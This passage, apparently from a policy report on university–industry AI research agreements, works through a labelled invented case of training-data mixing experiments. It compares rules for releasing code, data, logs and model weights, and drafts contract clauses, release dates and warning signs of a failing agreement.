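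The genome project kept a public index of the DNA regions that each centre intended to sequence. Under rules agreed in 1997, a claim lasted at most a year, and a centre could claim only about three times as much as it had released the year before. An AI register could put a similar time limit on secrecy. An entry marked "keep" would expire after a year unless its owner renewed it and gave a reason. Trade secrets that a party brought to the collaboration would need an exemption.

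### An invented case

The following case is invented, including its dates and numbers. A university group and a frontier developer want to know how the mix of training text affects a model, and how much a news archive adds. They train 60 small models of 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens each. Thirty of them train on public text only, with different shares of web pages, code and scientific papers. The other 30 also train on the archive, which the developer licenses from a publisher.

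All the training uses the developer's code and computers and a tokenizer that is already public. The university filters hazardous documents out of the public text. It also tunes copies of the 30 public-text models on public example answers so it can test them on questions.

The parties list ten artifacts:

| Artifact | Brought or made by | Trained on | What it reveals | Commercial value | Misuse risk | Needed for replication |
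|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer's training code | Developer | Nothing | How to train efficiently at scale | High | Low | No, if a simpler program works |
| 2. Experiment code | University | Nothing | How the study worked | Low | Low | Yes |
| 3. List of public documents and filtering code | University | Nothing | Which public text the team used | Low | Low | Yes |
| 4. Documents the filter removed | University | Nothing | Hazardous instructions | Low | High | Rarely |
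| 5. News archive | Developer, under licence | Nothing | The publisher's articles | High | Low | For the licensed half |
| 6. Settings and logs of all 60 runs | Both | Nothing, but they describe runs on both kinds of text | Which mixes work | High | Low | Yes |
| 7. Mixing formula with its constants | University | Fitted to all 60 runs | How much each source helps | High | Low | Yes |
| 8. Weights of the public-text models | Both | Public text | Little | Low | Low | Yes |
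| 9. Tuned copies, with the tuning script | University | Public text and examples | Little | Low | Low | Yes |
| 10. Weights of the licensed-text models | Both | Public and licensed text | Possibly passages from the archive | Medium | Low | For the licensed half |

The weights carry little misuse risk because the models are tiny. All 60 runs together use about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/140,000 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

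The formula is the most valuable result. Suppose a model's error on news text is 2 + e^(−3*r*), where *r* is the share of licensed text in the mix. The error is 3.00 with no licensed text, 2.74 with 10 percent and 2.55 with 20 percent. A competitor who knew the constant 3 could estimate how much a similar archive would help before paying for one. But the constant is only one number, so the university can withhold it and publish the rest of the formula.

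Before discussing any rule, each side writes down what it could not accept:

- **The developer** won't publish its training code. Its licence from the publisher also forbids releasing the archive or any weights trained on it. It wants six months of exclusive use of any result that shows how much the archive helps.
- **The university** must be able to publish everything that outsiders need to repeat the public half of the study, including the models it tested.
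- **Neither side** will publish the hazardous documents.

### Three ways to divide the ten artifacts

The table shows the result of applying each rule literally, assuming the contract defines licensed text as proprietary. "No" marks an outcome that at least one side would refuse.

| Artifact | Data-exposure rule | Training-stage rule | Artifact-by-artifact schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer's code | Release (no) | Release (no) | Developer keeps it |
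| 2. Experiment code | Release | Release | Release with the paper |
| 3. Public list and filter | Release | Release | Release with the paper |
| 4. Removed documents | Release (no) | Disputed | Approved researchers only |
| 5. News archive | Keep | Release (no) | Developer keeps it |
| 6. Settings and logs | Disputed | Release (no) | Public runs with the paper; the rest six months after the runs end |
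| 7. Mixing formula | Disputed | Release (no) | General form and public constants with the paper; the rest six months after the runs end |
| 8. Public-text weights | Release | Release | Release with the paper |
| 9. Tuned copies | Release | Keep (no) | Release with the paper |
| 10. Licensed-text weights | Keep | Release (no) | Approved researchers, on the developer's machines |

| | Data-exposure rule | Training-stage rule | Schedule |
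|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts released | 6 | 8 | 6, two of them in stages |
| Outcomes one side would refuse | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Artifacts in dispute | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The training-stage rule works badly here because almost the whole project is pretraining. Under the rule, the parties would publish the developer's code and the publisher's archive, since pretraining used both, but keep the harmless tuned models closed. The removed documents are in dispute because pretraining neither used nor produced them.

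The data-exposure rule needs only two amendments to avoid outcomes the parties would refuse. The contract can limit the rule to the project's results, which protects the developer's existing code, and add a safety check for hazardous material. The amended rule still doesn't settle whether the university can publish the logs and the formula. Neither was trained, but both depend on licensed text, so the developer can argue that its data influenced them. They are also the study's main findings, and a university could not sign a contract that left their publication undecided.

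The schedule's zero counts of unacceptable outcomes are weak evidence in its favor, because the parties wrote it after stating their limits. The totals also depend on those limits. If the developer gave up its six-month condition, the training-stage rule would produce four unacceptable outcomes instead of six. The schedule also takes longer to negotiate, and nobody can list every artifact in advance. A sensible compromise is to use the amended data-exposure rule as the default and write individual entries only for the artifacts it handles badly.

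Outsiders can't run the developer's training program, so the university has to supply a simpler one with its experiment code. If students write it after months of reading the developer's code, the developer may say that it contains trade secrets. They should start from an existing open-source program and check early that it gives similar results to the developer's.

### Dates for review and release

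The agreement uses the review and patent periods from the Ohio template:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2027 | The parties sign the agreement and the first version of the register |
| 1 February 2027 | Work begins |
| 1 September 2027 | The last run has ended, and the developer's six months begin |
| 1 October 2027 | The university sends the developer its draft paper |
| 31 October 2027 | Last day for the developer to object |
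| 1 November 2027 | The paper and the open artifacts come out, if there was no objection |
| 30 December 2027 | Latest end of a patent delay |
| 1 March 2028 | The university publishes the remaining settings, logs and constants |
| 15 April 2028 | A doctoral student submits a thesis that uses all the results |
| 1 March 2030 | Outside researchers' access to the licensed-text models ends |

The six months start when the runs end, because the developer can use the results from that day. If the six months started at publication, every delay to the paper would extend the developer's advantage.

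In the United States, results covered by the six-month hold lose the fundamental research exclusion until the hold ends. Some universities would refuse the hold. The developer could then run the 30 licensed-text models as a separate internal project, and the university would lose half of its study.

The register entry for the formula might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Artifact | 7a: general form and constants for public text. 7b: constant for licensed text |
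| Owner | University |
| Made from | Logs of runs 1 to 60 |
| Licence | CC BY 4.0, which allows reuse with credit |
| Release date | 7a: with the paper. 7b: 1 March 2028 |
| Place of release | The university's public repository |
| Person responsible | The lead researcher, with a named deputy |

### Wording for the hardest clauses

The definition of a restricted model has to cover indirect exposure as well as direct training. Microsoft's template defines training as giving the model the supplier's data to improve its predictions. That would cover the 30 licensed-text models, but not a later model that learned from their outputs. A wider definition could read:

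> "Restricted Weights" means the weights of any model that was (a) trained on the Licensed Text, (b) trained on the outputs or probabilities of a model in (a), or (c) made by merging a model in (a) or (b) with another model. Scores, logs and fitted constants are not Restricted Weights, whichever model they describe.

The last sentence protects the university. Without it, the developer could claim the mixing formula because the team had fitted it partly to restricted models.

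The clause on dates has to make publication automatic, so that the university doesn't need permission a second time:

> From the release date in the Register, the University may publish the artifact without further consent. The Developer may postpone that date once, by up to 60 days, to allow a patent application on an invention it has identified in writing. It may also require the University to remove passages of the Licensed Text or the Developer's code, but not findings. Changes in the Developer's products or plans do not affect a release date.

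The parties also need to be able to stop a dangerous release without giving the developer a general veto:

> The party due to publish an artifact may pause its release for up to 60 days if it has evidence that the artifact could help someone cause serious harm. It must consult the independent reviewer named in the Register. When the pause ends, it must publish the artifact, offer it to approved researchers, or explain in writing why neither is safe. The other party may request a pause but may not impose one.

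Under this wording, the university decides whether to hold back its own results, so the developer has no veto that could put the fundamental research exclusion at risk. The clause is adequate for models this small, but an agreement covering a model near the frontier would also need a fixed limit on dangerous abilities, agreed before training.

Finally, the contract needs a default for artifacts that nobody listed. The party whose staff made the artifact could own it and be free to publish it after 60 days' notice, unless it contains the archive, the developer's code or restricted weights. If both parties' staff made it, the parties would have 30 days to add an entry, after which the amended data-exposure rule would apply.

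### Signs that the agreement is failing

**Repeated extensions** are the easiest problem to spot. The university should first find out the cause. A late release may only mean that nobody has had time to clean up the code, as with the genome centres' technical problems in 1997, and an extra month of an engineer's time would fix that. If the developer keeps asking for more time without naming an invention, the university should refuse and publish on the date in the register. A second request for the same artifact could automatically go to a senior person on each side, who would have ten days to settle it. The original release date would stand during that time.

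A developer may also start **marking everything confidential**, including emails about meeting times. Staff often do this out of caution, but it leaves the academics unable to tell which information they have to protect. The Genesis data appendices let the government remove unauthorised markings after giving the team at least 30 days to resubmit the data with correct ones. A private contract can work the same way. The university would return the material and ask which register entry each mark refers to, and any mark the developer had not justified within 30 days would lapse.

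Another warning sign is a register that stops changing while the project keeps producing files. If the team has saved 90 checkpoints and the register describes only 60, the parties will probably argue about the other 30 at the end. Checking the register against the project's storage each month would take about an hour. The developer could also require an up-to-date register before each new training run, which would give the academics a strong reason to maintain it.

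Sometimes a researcher makes a side deal with the developer, such as a consulting contract that forbids discussing the project's training methods. The SGC requires its scientists to declare any project that conflicts with its open policy. If the board doesn't approve the project, the scientist has to turn it down or leave the SGC. A university could apply the same rule to members of the project team.

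**A thesis held back** is the most serious sign, because the student suffers for a dispute between two institutions. In the invented case, every result is due to be public six weeks before the thesis deadline. If the developer still objects in April 2028, the university's lawyers should handle the objection and the student should submit on time, if necessary to examiners who have agreed to confidentiality. The student should also have planned a thesis from the start that could pass on the public-text experiments alone. If the university can't get the objection withdrawn before the student graduates, it shouldn't assign another student to the project.
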